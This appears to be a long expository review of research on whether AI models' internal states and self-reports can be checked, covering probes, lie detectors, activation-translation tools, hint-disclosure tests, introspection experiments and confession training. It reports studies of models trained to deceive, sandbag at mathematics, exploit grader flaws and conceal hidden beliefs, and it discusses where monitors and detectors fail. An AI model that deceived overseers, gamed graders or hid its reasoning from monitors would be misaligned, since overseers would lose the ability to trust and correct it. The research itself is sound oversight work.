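*Spilling the Beans* (2025) provides more direct evidence that training can teach a model to report its own beliefs. The researchers trained language models to say whether their previous answer was true, then tested whether this honesty carried over to other situations. To separate belief from fact, they chose difficult questions that a model got wrong in all ten attempts, giving the same wrong answer at least 70% of the time. They treated that answer as the model's belief.

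When the researchers trained the model to call its wrong answer false and the correct answer true, it lost most of its wider honesty. When they reversed the labels, so that its statements matched its beliefs but contradicted the facts, it regained much of that honesty. The model had apparently learned something closer to "say what I believe" than "say what is labeled true". Correct labels can therefore train a system to be dishonest if they go beyond what it knows. The developers of the SmartVault would face the opposite difficulty, because their reporter would have access to facts missing from the labels. They could not repeat the experiment on hidden tampering, because separating belief from fact required questions with known answers.

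## Can a model's internals supply the missing ground truth?

If a predictor has worked out that a diamond is gone, some part of its computation must reflect this, and people might learn to read it. A model's internals can supply missing facts this way only if something connects an internal state to the fact. So far, researchers have mostly established such connections where they already knew the answer.

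Access to a system's internals does not by itself supply the missing ground truth, because even a distinguisher with code access only compares real and simulated outcomes. Let $H$ be the system's activations, the numbers its network computes while processing an input. If the system's input included something that nobody recorded, $H$ may carry information about the unrecorded fact $Z$. But records of the case, the outcome and $H$ do not determine $\Pr(Z=1\mid H)$, the probability of the fact given the activations. That probability has to come from cases in which someone recorded $Z$, or from an assumption.

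In the hospital scan example, knowing the scanner's accuracy made biopsies unnecessary. A tool for reading activations is like that scanner, and someone has to establish its accuracy.

### How a probe works

The simplest such tool is a linear probe, a small classifier that takes activations as input:

$$p(h)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot h+b)}}.$$

Here $h$ is the list of activations at one layer of the network, $w$ gives each activation a weight, and $b$ shifts the result up or down. Training adjusts $w$ and $b$ until $p(h)$ is close to 1 for examples labelled 1 and close to 0 for examples labelled 0. Researchers then test the probe on labelled examples they held back, often using the AUC.

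The training labels determine what a probe detects. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) trains probes to detect lies. A user asks a language model whether a statement is true, and a separate instruction tells the model to be truthful or to deceive. A reply counts as a lie if the model was told to deceive and gave a wrong answer to a question it otherwise gets right. The paper then tests the probes on other types of lie, because a probe might detect only the type in its training data.

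A probe's good score can be misleading. In 2009 researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and found brain regions that seemed to predict the emotions shown, because the standard analysis had not corrected for the number of comparisons. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) warn that probes and even causal analyses can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. Running the same probe on a random network is a useful check, but it does not show whether a probe that passes has found truth or something that usually accompanies truth.

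### Contrast-consistent search

One early hope was to find truth in the activations without any labels. In 2022 Collin Burns and colleagues published a method called contrast-consistent search (CCS), which relies on the fact that a statement and its negation cannot both be true. For each question, the method gives the model one version with the answer "yes" and one with the answer "no", and collects the activations $h^+$ and $h^-$. It subtracts the average from each set so that the probe cannot simply detect the word "yes". It then chooses the probe that minimises the average of

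$$\big(p(h^+)+p(h^-)-1\big)^2+\min\big(p(h^+),\,p(h^-)\big)^2 .$$

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. The second term penalizes a probe that assigns 0.5 to everything, giving it a loss of 0.25 per question. A probe that assigns 0.9 to "yes" and 0.2 to "no" has a loss of $0.01+0.04=0.05$.

Across six models and ten sets of questions, CCS was on average about 4 percentage points more accurate than the models' own answers. It also stayed accurate when misleading prompts made the models answer wrongly. But swapping "true" and "false" in all of a perfectly consistent probe's answers doesn't change its loss, so someone still has to know at least one correct answer to tell which output means "true".

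Truth is also not the only property that fits this loss, as Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues proved in 2023. Take any function $f$ that assigns 1 or 0 to each question $q$, and let

$$p(h^+)=f(q),\qquad p(h^-)=1-f(q).$$

The loss is then zero for any $f$. If $f(q)$ is 1 whenever a human evaluator would say yes, the probe is a human simulator and still has zero loss. The forecasts for the coastal city had the same weakness, since they were all wrong despite being consistent.

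A linear probe cannot compute every function $f$, so the theorem leaves open whether CCS finds the wrong one in practice. Farquhar and colleagues tested this by altering the prompts. When they added either "banana" or "shed" at random to the end of each prompt, the probe often sorted the examples by that word. When they added the opinion of a character called Alice, it often sorted them by her opinion. CCS appears to find whichever yes-or-no property is most prominent in the activations, which may not be truth.

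In 2023, Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann found that CCS and an earlier supervised probe generalised poorly, for example from plain statements to negated ones. They also argued that matching the truth on a set of test questions is not enough to make an internal state a belief, because "true" may coincide with "widely believed" on those questions. A belief, in their view, should also guide what the system does. They left open the possibility that language models have beliefs, since keeping track of the truth may help a model predict text. In a later paper they proposed four standards for a belief-like state: accuracy, coherence, uniformity across subjects, and use by the model. CCS tests only a small part of coherence.

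### Labels that coincide in training

Supervised probes can confuse truth with something else too. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) demonstrates this with a game. A language model's prompt contains a secret bit, 0 or 1, and then someone asks the model for it. The model should tell an ally the truth and a rival the opposite.

If a truth probe is trained only on conversations with allies, the true bit and the answer the game prescribes are always the same, so training on either label produces the same probe. In conversations with rivals, the two labels are always opposite, so if the probe's AUC for truth is $a$, its AUC for the prescribed answer is $1-a$.

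Jayabahu compared these probes with others trained on conversations with both allies and rivals, always labelled with the true bit. The table gives each probe's AUC for truth at the network's last layer, measured on held-out conversations with rivals.

| Model | False answers to rivals | Probe trained on allies only | Probe trained on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 9B, rewarded for deceiving rivals | 100% | 0.006 | 1.000 |
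| Llama 8B, rewarded for deceiving rivals | 100% | 0.056 | 1.000 |
| Qwen 14B, instructed to deceive rivals | 93.7% | 0.019 | 1.000 |
| Llama 8B, gives rivals a constant answer | 46.5% | 0.815 | 1.000 |
| Mistral 7B, gives rivals a constant answer | 53.5% | 0.969 | 1.000 |

An AUC of 0.006 means that the probe ranked the conversations almost perfectly backwards. The second probe recovered the true bit from the same activations, so the first probe's result does not show that the model had learned to hide the truth or had stopped representing it.

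As in the SmartVault's easy cases, two interpretations fit every label in the first probe's training data, and they give different answers only when the model deceives someone. The second probe avoids this ambiguity because its training data include the truth about conversations in which the model lied. It also had about twice as many examples, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from separating the two labels. In addition, the prompt states the bit, so the probe may be reading a stored copy of it. In versions of the game where the model had to infer the bit, no model reliably deceived rivals.

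Retraining a probe for each new prompt can create another false alarm. Jayabahu gave one model 14 instructions without changing its weights. On conversations with rivals, the retrained probes had AUCs from 0.080 to 1.000, while a single probe trained on a reference instruction stayed between 0.875 and 1.000. For the instruction with the largest gap, the retrained probe scored 0.080 and the reference probe scored 0.986 on the same conversations, although both scored 1.000 on conversations with allies.

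### Models with planted secrets

Researchers can test whether a probe finds what a model knows but does not report by training a model to give wrong answers under known conditions. In 2023 Alex Mallen and colleagues trained "quirky" language models that made systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt but answered correctly when "Alice" appeared. The researchers could train a probe on easier questions with "Alice" in the prompt and test it on harder ones with "Bob", where they knew the answers but had not trained the probe on comparable labels.

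The best probes recovered 89% of the gap in AUC between truthful and untruthful contexts, and 75% when the questions were harder than those in training. For example, if a model's outputs had an AUC of 0.9 with Alice and 0.2 with Bob, a probe that recovered 89% of the gap would have an AUC of about 0.82 with Bob.

These probes generalised well from truthful contexts, whereas Jayabahu's probes trained only on allies did not. The choice of layer may explain part of the difference. Mallen and colleagues had the most success in the middle layers, and Jayabahu reports that the probes that gave reversed classifications at the last layer were perfect at some earlier layers. A developer without labelled examples of deception would not know which layer to trust.

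A benchmark by Fabien Roger and colleagues, also from 2023, is closer to the SmartVault. It has four datasets of text-based cases, and each case has several measurements of whether some outcome occurred. The measurements can all be positive either because the outcome occurred or because something tampered with them. The designers know which cases involve tampering, but a detection method gets trustworthy labels only for cases without it. The methods they tried beat simple baselines on most of the datasets but fell short of the best possible performance.

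A planted secret can also be a fact that the model acts on but denies knowing. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained one model to hint at a secret word without saying it, a second to follow encoded instructions that it refuses to reveal, and a third to answer as if it knows the user's gender while denying that it does. The third learned from 500 examples that never state the gender. They mixed in at least ten times as much ordinary conversation so that such narrow training would not leave artificially obvious traces in the activations.

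A smaller language model then acted as auditor and tried to guess each secret. Some auditors received information from the activations. One source was the logit lens, which shows what words the model would produce if its computation stopped at an intermediate layer. Another was a sparse autoencoder (SAE), which breaks activations into a small number of features that people can often interpret. Both sources helped, but methods that didn't use the model's internals worked better. The most effective was to write the beginning of the model's reply, such as "My secret is:", and let the model continue. Another successful method was to have the model write the user's next message instead of its own reply.

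This may be due as much to the secrets as to the methods. The models had learned not to reveal their secrets when asked, but that training may not have covered completing a half-written confession. The methods might work less well on a model with stronger reasons to conceal something.

### Detecting other kinds of lies

A model that makes a false statement is not necessarily lying. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) point out in *Did you lie?* that a model trained to say that the sky is green may have come to believe it, or may say it by reflex, without holding any belief about the sky's color. They reviewed seven families of models that researchers had trained to conceal something and found little evidence that most of them held the beliefs they supposedly lied about. For example, the model that Cywiński and colleagues had trained to treat users as female still assumed a male user 23% of the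 time on new questions.

Cooney and colleagues, at the UK's AI Security Institute, trained 13 models with seven kinds of hidden behaviour. One treats every user as female and denies knowing the user's gender. Others invent academic citations or deliberately do badly at mathematics, and deny it. These models write out their reasoning before answering, and the researchers kept only training examples where that reasoning showed the hidden belief. They also checked whether the beliefs carried over to new tasks, such as translating a sentence into French, where the grammar depends on the speaker's gender. The better of their two base models acted on the planted gender in 78% of such cases. The models trained to underperform in mathematics reasoned about doing so on 94% of new questions.

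They then compared four lie detectors on these models and on models that were only instructed to lie. The scores below are medians of balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers identified as honest. Random guessing scores 0.5.

| Detector | Instructed lies | Trained lies |
|---|---|---|
| Probe trained on honest and deceptive instructions | 0.85 | 0.52 |
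| Probe on the model's answer to "did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| Classifier using answers to 50 unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 |

The fourth detector, a language model that read the written reasoning, scored highest on the trained liars, at 0.82. It had an advantage because the researchers had chosen training examples in which the reasoning revealed the belief.

Part of the decline comes from the choice of threshold. The first probe still had an AUC of 0.75 on the trained liars, so it tended to score lies above honest answers, but a threshold set on ordinary conversations hardly separated them. The causes also differ between detectors. The first probe and the classifier did badly even on models given the same secrets through instructions instead of training. The "did you lie?" probe did well on those models, so training itself seems to have weakened its signal.

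Across 31 models, all four detectors were better at catching instructed lies when the model was more capable. But even on GLM 5.1, one of the larger models, the best detector that used activations or token probabilities scored only 0.91. If 1% of answers were lies, a detector that caught 91% of lies and cleared 91% of honest answers would flag about 9 lies and 89 honest answers in every 1,000, so fewer than one flag in ten would be correct. Cooney and colleagues conclude that current detectors cannot support high-confidence claims about what a model believes, but they find it more plausible that the detectors could contribute to a wider audit.

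An average across different kinds of deception can hide a failure on the kind that matters most. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) reports detector AUCs of 0.94 and 0.98 for two models, but more than 90% of the deceptive responses in each test came from instructions to deceive. The AUCs were 0.90 to 1.00 for instructed deception alone and only 0.53 to 0.72 for uninstructed deception. Some of the uninstructed cases are also hard to classify because they misled by omission or selective framing, and several disclosed the damaging fact almost as plainly as the truthful response did.

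The format of the text also affects how well a probe works. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026), which tests eight earlier probes on models playing characters with false beliefs, notes that a probe trained on bare factual statements can perform poorly on ordinary chat.

Reading the model's written reasoning may also become less useful. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Lindsey gives this as a reason to develop monitors that inspect activations.

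### Translating activations into text

A probe tests for one property, which its designers must choose in advance. Newer tools can describe activations in sentences. *LatentQA* introduced a method that trains one language model to take another's activations as input and answer open-ended questions about them. No ready-made list pairs activations with their meanings, so the researchers generated labels automatically. For instance, they could take activations from a conversation whose opening instruction was known, then ask about a property that the instruction had specified.

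Adam Karvonen and colleagues developed the approach further in 2025 and called such models activation oracles. They found that the oracles answered better if they were first trained to reconstruct the text around an activation. They also reported that oracles could recover information that a model had learned in training but that did not appear in its input.

In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) identify the main limitation of supervised tools like these, which is that researchers can train them only where they can obtain the truth about what the activations encode. When the team tested its own oracles, rewording a question could shift the scores by 10%, and the oracles confidently invented explanations. One, asked about a reply on electronic locks, produced an unrelated story about a memorable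 brand name.

Their alternative, the natural language autoencoder, needs no labels for what an activation means. A verbaliser turns an activation $h$ into a short text $z$, and a reconstructor tries to recover the activation from the text alone. Training minimises

$$\mathbb E\big[\lVert h-\mathrm{AR}(z)\rVert^2\big],$$

the average squared distance between the real activation and the reconstruction $\mathrm{AR}(z)$. Both parts begin as copies of the model under study and first practise on summaries written by another model. After training, the reconstructions accounted for 60% to 80% of the variation in the activations.

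This gives the tool a recorded quantity to match, but that quantity is the activation, so the text could be a private code that only the reconstructor understands. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested for this by paraphrasing the texts, shuffling their points and translating them into French. Reconstruction became only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to be in the words' ordinary meaning.

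The texts still contain many false statements. In a passage about Korean historical records, the tool named a source that the passage never mentioned. Statements about a passage's general theme were more reliable than specific details, and statements that recurred across neighbouring words were more likely to be true. The rate of false statements stayed roughly flat during training, even as reconstruction improved. The researchers could measure this because they had the passages, but they had no equivalent record of the model's reasoning, so they could not measure how often statements about it were false.

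This difficulty is clearest when researchers ask whether a model suspects that it is being tested. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that the tool found signs of such suspicion on 26% of problems in a coding benchmark and on less than 1% of ordinary conversations. Nobody can check these figures against the model's actual suspicions, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues examined whether the measurements changed when suspicion should rise or fall. They compared tests with real use, rewrote test questions to look more natural, and pushed the activations towards or away from a direction associated with being tested. The measurements generally changed as expected, even where the model's text mentioned no suspicion.

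They conclude that the tool can detect unspoken suspicion, but that a reading of 20% does not mean the model suspects a test 20% of the time. The evidence is a little weaker than it looks, because a tool that detected only a question's resemblance to an exam would respond the same way to the first two changes. The third change adds a "being tested" signal to the activations, which the tool might detect even if the model's beliefs had not changed.

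An experiment with a planted motive provides a firmer test. Researchers trained a model to exploit known flaws in the system that graded its answers, which led to odd habits such as adding chocolate to recipes. AI auditors had to find the common cause of these habits without seeing the training data. According to Anthropic, even with the new tool the auditors succeeded only 12% to 15% of the time, compared with less than 3% without it.

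Anthropic now runs monitors based on such translation tools in production. Lindsey says the tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

### The validation regress

Researchers validate these tools on cases where they know the answer, but want to use them on cases where nobody does. To trust a tool on those cases, they need evidence that it works the same way there. If that evidence comes from another tool, they must validate that tool too.

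In an invented example, a probe for the SmartVault flags 95% of known thefts and 5% of cases in which the diamond is safe. Developers run it on 1,000 new cases. Two worlds would each produce about 95 flags:

| | World 1 | World 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Thefts like those in the validation data | 50 | 50 |
| Thefts of a new kind | 0 | 50 |
| Diamond safe | 950 | 900 |
| Expected flags | 95 | 95 |

In world 2, the probe scores the new thefts like safe cases and flags only 5% of them. Its score of 0.95 on the known thefts is accurate in both worlds. If the activations and all other records also have the same distribution in both, they can't show which world is real.

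Planted facts help because researchers can compare a tool's answer with the planted fact, and can make the validation cases resemble the ones they worry about, including deliberate deception and difficult questions. This is how Cooney and colleagues discovered that detectors with good scores on instructed lies failed on trained ones. But researchers can learn more from a failure on planted facts than from a success, because the 13 models had only seven hidden behaviours and two closely related base models, and they are not a random sample of the ways an AI system might come to deceive.

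Planting a belief also involves a circularity, as Cooney and colleagues acknowledge. To confirm that a model holds a hidden belief, researchers must detect it, which is itself a form of lie detection. Their test cases therefore include only lies that some method can already expose. The test would miss any belief that left no trace in the model's reasoning or behaviour, although a detector would be most valuable for such beliefs.

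Researchers can also change an internal state and observe the effect. When asked to complete a couplet whose first line ends in "grab it", Claude Opus 4.6 usually rhymed with "rabbit". Text produced from its activations at the end of the first line already mentioned rabbits. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues edited that text to refer to a mouse, converted both versions back into activations, and added the difference between them to the model's activations. The model then ended the couplet with "mouse" or "house" about half the time.

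In a second experiment, the user asked for an odd number, but the prompt showed that the model would earn a reward for even ones. The model usually gave an even number. When the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the translated text and altered the activations to match, the model gave odd numbers more often than it did after a random change. The edit did not mention any particular answer, so it probably affected something the model used to choose its answer. But the original behaviour was fragile, and the researchers could not reproduce it through the public version of the model.

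Experiments like these can show that a model uses a state, which is one of Herrmann and Levinstein's standards for belief, but they do not always show what the state represents. In the SmartVault, a state for "people will think the diamond is gone" could affect a reporter's answers just as much as a state for "the diamond is gone". Their effects on the predictor should differ, however. Suppose a screen hides the pedestal and later rips. Only switching on the state for "the diamond is gone" should make the predictor predict that the rip will reveal an empty pedestal. This test works only if the diamond's absence eventually affects the footage. If a thief leaves a fake that nobody could ever distinguish from the diamond, the two states may have the same effects on everything the predictor outputs.

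Agreement between different methods can also support a reading, just as microscopes built on unrelated principles support one another in Hacking's example. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. The translated activations suggested that it represented the user as a Russian speaker well before it replied. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues then searched the training data and found English translations of foreign-language questions paired with answers left in the original language. This strongly supports the reading because the training data would have been the same whatever the tool had produced.

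In another case, researchers rigged a calculator to return 492 for a sum whose answer was 491, and the model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. Text translated from its activations suggested that the model had worked out 491 beforehand. A second method, which traces how internal features affect an answer, supported this explanation. But the two methods are not fully independent, because both read the same activations and could share an error if those activations were misleading.

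Adding more methods does not help if they all miss the same thefts, as with forecasters who share an error. In the tests by Cooney and colleagues, all three detectors based on activations or token probabilities became much worse on the same trained liars. New tools such as the J++ lens may do better. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe it as more reliable at showing the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning, but its designers also compared it with earlier versions on tasks chosen for evaluation.

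Random inspections could again distinguish the two worlds, but only if they included vaults the probe did not flag. In the invented example, the probe leaves about 905 vaults unflagged, of which about 50 have lost their diamond in world 2 and only two or three in world 1. Opening 50 of these unflagged vaults at random would reveal at least one theft about 94% of the time in world 2, compared with 13% in world 1. Inspecting only the flagged vaults would miss nearly all the thefts of the new kind. A model's suspicion that it is being tested cannot be checked this way, because there is no equivalent of opening the vault.

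## Which statements by an AI system about itself can be tested?

Some statements an AI system makes about itself can be checked by observation. If a language model predicts that it would answer a question with "Paris", we can ask it the question. But if it reports that it is suffering, there is no observation that everyone would accept as a test. The table sorts self-reports by what could show whether they are true.

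| Subject of the report | Example | What could settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour on a given input | "I would choose the safer investment" | Running the system on that input |
| The cause of an answer | "The professor's opinion did not affect me" | Rerunning the system without the opinion |
| Conduct in a situation nobody can stage | "I would act the same if nobody could ever check" | The situation itself, if it ever occurs |
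| An internal state | "I am thinking about bread" | Planting the state, or a validated way of reading it |
| Experience | "I am suffering" | No accepted test |

### Rerunning a model with one input changed

Software is a partial exception to the limit on counterfactual claims, because developers can rerun a program from the same starting point, while doctors cannot reset a patient. Developers can save a language model's weights, its full input and the random numbers that help select its words, then run it again with one sentence removed and record both outcomes. They can therefore check a model's claim that "the hint did not affect me" by running it again without the hint.

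In an invented example, a model answers 100 multiple-choice questions, then answers them again with an added hint that a professor favours a different option. 60 answers change to that option, and in 15 of those cases the model's explanation cites the professor's view as an influence. The model has therefore disclosed the hint's influence in 15/60, or a quarter, of the cases where it changed the answer. The other 40 answers are excluded because the hint didn't change them, so there was no influence to disclose. The estimate is rough because there are so few cases, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about 16% to 37%.

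Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so some answers would change even without a hint. Suppose the developers ask the original questions again and 10 answers still change to the professor's option. The hint then accounts for only about 50 of the 60 changes. If all 15 admissions are among those 50, the disclosure rate is 30%.

For a single answer, randomness brings back part of the counterfactual problem. Suppose the model picks option B 80% of the time with the hint and 20% without it. By the earlier bounds on the probability of necessity, the hint made the difference in 75% to 100% of the B answers given with it. Rerunning the model without the hint but with the same random numbers gives a definite result for each answer. That result depends on how the software turns the numbers into words, so two programs with identical probabilities could give different results.

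What a test shows also depends on how developers alter the input. If they delete the line about the professor and the answer changes, the cause may have been the professor's authority or just the mention of B. They can separate the two by attributing the same opinion to an anonymous student. If the model still answers B, the professor's standing made no difference. Deleting one hint at a time can also miss an influence. If two hints favour B and either would be enough, deleting one changes nothing, so a model that denied the influence of each would pass both tests even though the hints together had decided its answer.

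A reset also covers only what developers control. If an AI agent has emailed a customer, developers can replay the agent's actions, but they can't rerun the customer's side of the exchange.

### Does written reasoning disclose hints?

Researchers have run such tests mainly on reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before they answer. In 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic added six kinds of hint to multiple-choice questions. According to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), their main result was that when a hint had changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Models rewarded in training for exploiting hints mentioned doing so in less than 2% of cases.

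Young repeated the test on 12 models with publicly available weights. Each model answered 498 questions once without a hint and once with each of the six kinds of hint, for a total of 41,832 runs. Some hints gave the answer as a user's opinion, for example, while others placed it in metadata. Young set the models' temperature to zero, which removes most of the randomness in their answers. Hints changed the answer in 10,276 runs. ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash acknowledged the hint in 39.7% of its changed answers, the lowest rate, and DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale did so in 89.9%, the highest. The low rates of 2025 are therefore not typical of all reasoning models.

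The change in an answer is easy to record, but someone has to decide what counts as an acknowledgement. Young cites a comparison of three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases. The overall acknowledgement rates differed by up to 12.9 percentage points, and on hints that appealed to a user's opinion, some of the methods agreed with each other barely more often than they would by chance.

A keyword search also found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the models' reasoning but only 28.6% of their final answers. Young suggests that models recognise the influence and then suppress it. The keyword counts are weak evidence for this, because a model can mention a hint without stating that the hint affected its answer, and a final answer normally omits most of the reasoning.

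*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025) objects that an explanation that leaves out a hint may be incomplete without being false. In the invented example, the model failed to admit the hint's influence in 45 cases. If it denied the influence in 5 of them and did not mention it in the other 40, only the 5 denials are false statements. The disclosure rate of 25% does not distinguish denials from omissions.

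Zaman and Srivastava tested whether hints missing from one explanation would appear in others by sampling many explanations from three small models and looking at those that followed the hint. When the hint was a professor's opinion, the chance that at least one of 16 explanations mentioned it was close to 90% for one model and below 50% for the other two. Extra attempts barely helped when the hint was in metadata or visual marks. Even a model that mentions the hint only 13% of the time has an 89% chance of mentioning it at least once in 16 independent attempts, so a user who reads one explanation would usually not see the hint mentioned.

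Their stronger evidence comes from replacing explanations that did not mention the hint with three dots. In many settings, this changed more than 20% of the answers, so the written reasoning had contributed to the answer even though it left out one of the causes. A rerun test of hints measures whether an explanation discloses a particular influence, not how accurate the rest of the explanation is.

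### Can models predict their own behaviour?

We can test a report about behaviour on a given input by running the model on that input. It is harder to find out whether the model has information about itself that an outsider lacks. A report can be true without such information, but then another model could have made the same report, and we have less reason to trust the model's reports in cases that outsiders would get wrong.

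Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*, tested whether a model can predict its own behavior better than another model can, using models that are now old. They fine-tuned Llama 70B on 30,000 examples to predict features of its own responses, such as the second character of its reply or whether it would choose a wealth-seeking option. They then trained GPT-4o, a more capable model, on the same kind of facts about Llama. On new tasks, Llama predicted its own behavior correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o predicted Llama's correctly 31.8% of the time. When they swapped the roles, GPT-4o predicted its own behavior correctly 49.4% of the time, and Llama predicted GPT-4o's correctly 36.6% of the time.

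They also retrained GPT-4o on another model's answers, which changed its behaviour, but did not retrain its predictions about itself. Where its behaviour had changed, its predictions matched the new behaviour 35.4% of the time and the old behaviour 21.7%. Binder and colleagues suggest that the model may work out its likely response internally and then report the feature it was asked about. This would explain why the models did no better than simple guessing when the response was long, as with a movie review.

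The advantage also disappeared where it would have been most useful, in predicting whether a hint or a challenge such as "Are you sure?" would change Llama's answer. Llama was right 74.5% of the time, and GPT-4o was right 76.5% of the time.

Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, point out that a model might predict its own behavior better than another model can simply because the two models are different. They compared 21 models, including some that differed only in their random starting point. They measured which sentence in a pair each model gave the higher probability, then asked the model which was better English. If a model had special access to its own probabilities, its answers should match them better than they matched those of a nearly identical model. The researchers found no such advantage. The models weren't trained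 to predict themselves, so the test doesn't refute the results for fine-tuned models, but it shows that good answers about language need not come from introspection.

More recent results are also mixed. *Me, Myself, and $\pi$* (2026) reports that leading models do have privileged access to their own behaviour, but their performance does not transfer easily between tasks. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) notes that training models to predict themselves also changes the behaviour they are predicting, so researchers have to measure it again afterwards. Binder and colleagues had partly allowed for this by training the outside model on the fine-tuned model's behaviour.

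### Habits from training

Models can sometimes describe habits they learned in training, even when no training example described them. Betley and colleagues showed this in 2025. Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues repeated the result in three settings in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (2025). They trained one model to prefer risky gambles, another to write insecure code, and others to play a word game in which they manipulate a user into saying a particular word. They then asked the models questions such as "Which do you prefer: risk or safety?" The self-descriptions were accurate 100% of the time for gambling, 85% for code, and 66% and 56% for two versions of the word game.

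The researchers could check these answers because they had chosen the habits. They also reproduced the effect by adding a single vector to a model's activations, which suggests a simple explanation. A vector that promotes the concept of risk could make a model both choose gambles and answer "risk" when asked what it prefers, without the model examining its own choices.

Such reports can still be useful. *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (2026) found that models described themselves as more harmful after training made them so, and as less harmful after further training reversed the change. The effects were clearer in models trained on trivia than on code. The study recommends asking models about their own dispositions as well as testing their behaviour. The models' reports could be checked only because the study measured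 harmfulness separately.

### Conduct in situations nobody can stage

People most want to know how a system would behave in situations that testing cannot reproduce. For example, a model might report that it would follow instructions even if it controlled a power grid and knew that nobody could stop it. Developers can present the model with this scenario, but it may detect that the scenario is false. To show that the model believed it, they would need a reliable way to read the model's internal state.

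In principle, the model's weights determine how it would respond to any input, or how likely each response would be. But nobody can construct the input needed for the test. Two models might behave identically on everything developers can write and differ only when they encounter, say, real news from 2035. The developers' records would then be the same for both models, as in the earlier argument about two worlds. A record that distinguishes them may come too late to help, as with long-range forecasts.

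If an AI system reports accurately on ordinary situations, that is some evidence that its reports on extraordinary ones are accurate too, but current results give little reason to extrapolate far. Binder and colleagues found that training models to predict their own behavior did not consistently improve their performance on most other tests of self-knowledge.

### Can models report injected concepts?

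Researchers can obtain ground truth about a model's internal state by planting that state. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, recorded a model's activations when it was about to discuss a particular word and subtracted its average activations for other words. The difference represents the word's concept. Lindsey then told the model that someone might inject a "thought", added the difference to its activations during an unrelated conversation, and asked whether it detected an injected thought.

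With the best settings, Claude Opus 4.1 detected the injection and named the concept in about 20% of trials. It never reported an injection in the 100 trials without one. A trial counted as a success only if the model reported the injection before mentioning the concept, because after mentioning it, the model could have noticed the concept by reading its own words. Injections did not make it answer "yes" to unrelated questions whose correct answer was "no".

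Lindsey requires an introspective report to be accurate and to depend on the state it describes, and that dependence can't run through the model's own output. The report must also come from an internal representation of the state as a state. For example, the model must represent that it is thinking about bread, not just have an impulse to say "bread". Lindsey acknowledges that the experiments provide only indirect evidence of such a representation.

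Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, later reproduced the basic effect in open models but interpreted it more narrowly. They injected 821 concepts into two large models. At the best layer, Qwen3-235B detected the injection in 53.9% of its coherent responses, but it named the right concept in at most 13.9% at any layer. Of its wrong guesses, 74.8% were "apple". They conclude that the models can detect that something is unusual without identifying it, and then make up the content.

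Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, doubt that the models detect injections specifically. In Lindsey's trials, "someone altered my activations" and "something is unusual" were always true together. To separate them, Singh and colleagues added a condition in which they told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with some concept but left its activations alone. Llama 70B and Qwen 32B often reported this as an injected thought. Even when they could answer "the prompt was manipulated", they failed to distinguish prompt manipulation from injection. These were different models from Lindsey's, but the result shows that the original design cannot establish what a model is detecting.

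The signal may also be easy to find. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) altered a model's activations during one of nine sentences and asked the model which one. Early in training, a simple probe could identify the sentence 98.3% of the time, while the model's own answers were no better than chance, at 11.1%. After pretraining and some further training, the model reached 89.6%. The probe did better than chance even on an untrained network. The model may therefore need only a prominent trace of the disturbance to answer correctly, without wider access to its own reasoning.

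*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) found that, in one model, features that respond to injections suppress features that would otherwise produce a "no". This is evidence of a real detection mechanism and not just a general tendency to say "yes", although a detector of general irregularities could work the same way. Removing the model's tendency to refuse requests raised the detection rate from 10.8% to 63.8% and the false alarm rate from 0% to 7.3%. Training a model to deny inner states may therefore hide a signal that it could otherwise report.

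The prompt also affects accuracy. *Latent Introspection* (2026) found that giving Llama 70B a document about introspection cut its accuracy from 75.2% to 37.9%, while a similar document helped a smaller Qwen model.

All these experiments use artificial disturbances. If a model reports that it was unsure about an ordinary answer, nobody has planted the uncertainty, so checking the report requires a probe or another tool that researchers have validated on similar states.

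### Training models to confess

*Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains a method that OpenAI researchers introduced in 2025 for training models to admit their own misbehaviour. After the model answers a request, it receives a separate request to write a confession. In the confession, the model lists what a good answer should have achieved, assesses whether its answer did so, and notes any uncertainties. Another AI model judges the confession and rewards it only for honesty. The confession does not affect the reward for the original answer, so a model that cheated can keep the reward it gained and earn another for admitting it.

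The judge has no ground-truth labels. The method assumes that a true confession is easier to produce and verify than an elaborate lie. Let $h$ be the probability that the judge accepts an honest confession and $f$ the probability that it accepts a false denial. The model does better by confessing when $h>f$. A model that has rigged a software test can show how it did so, which makes $h$ high even if the judge would not have found the trick alone.

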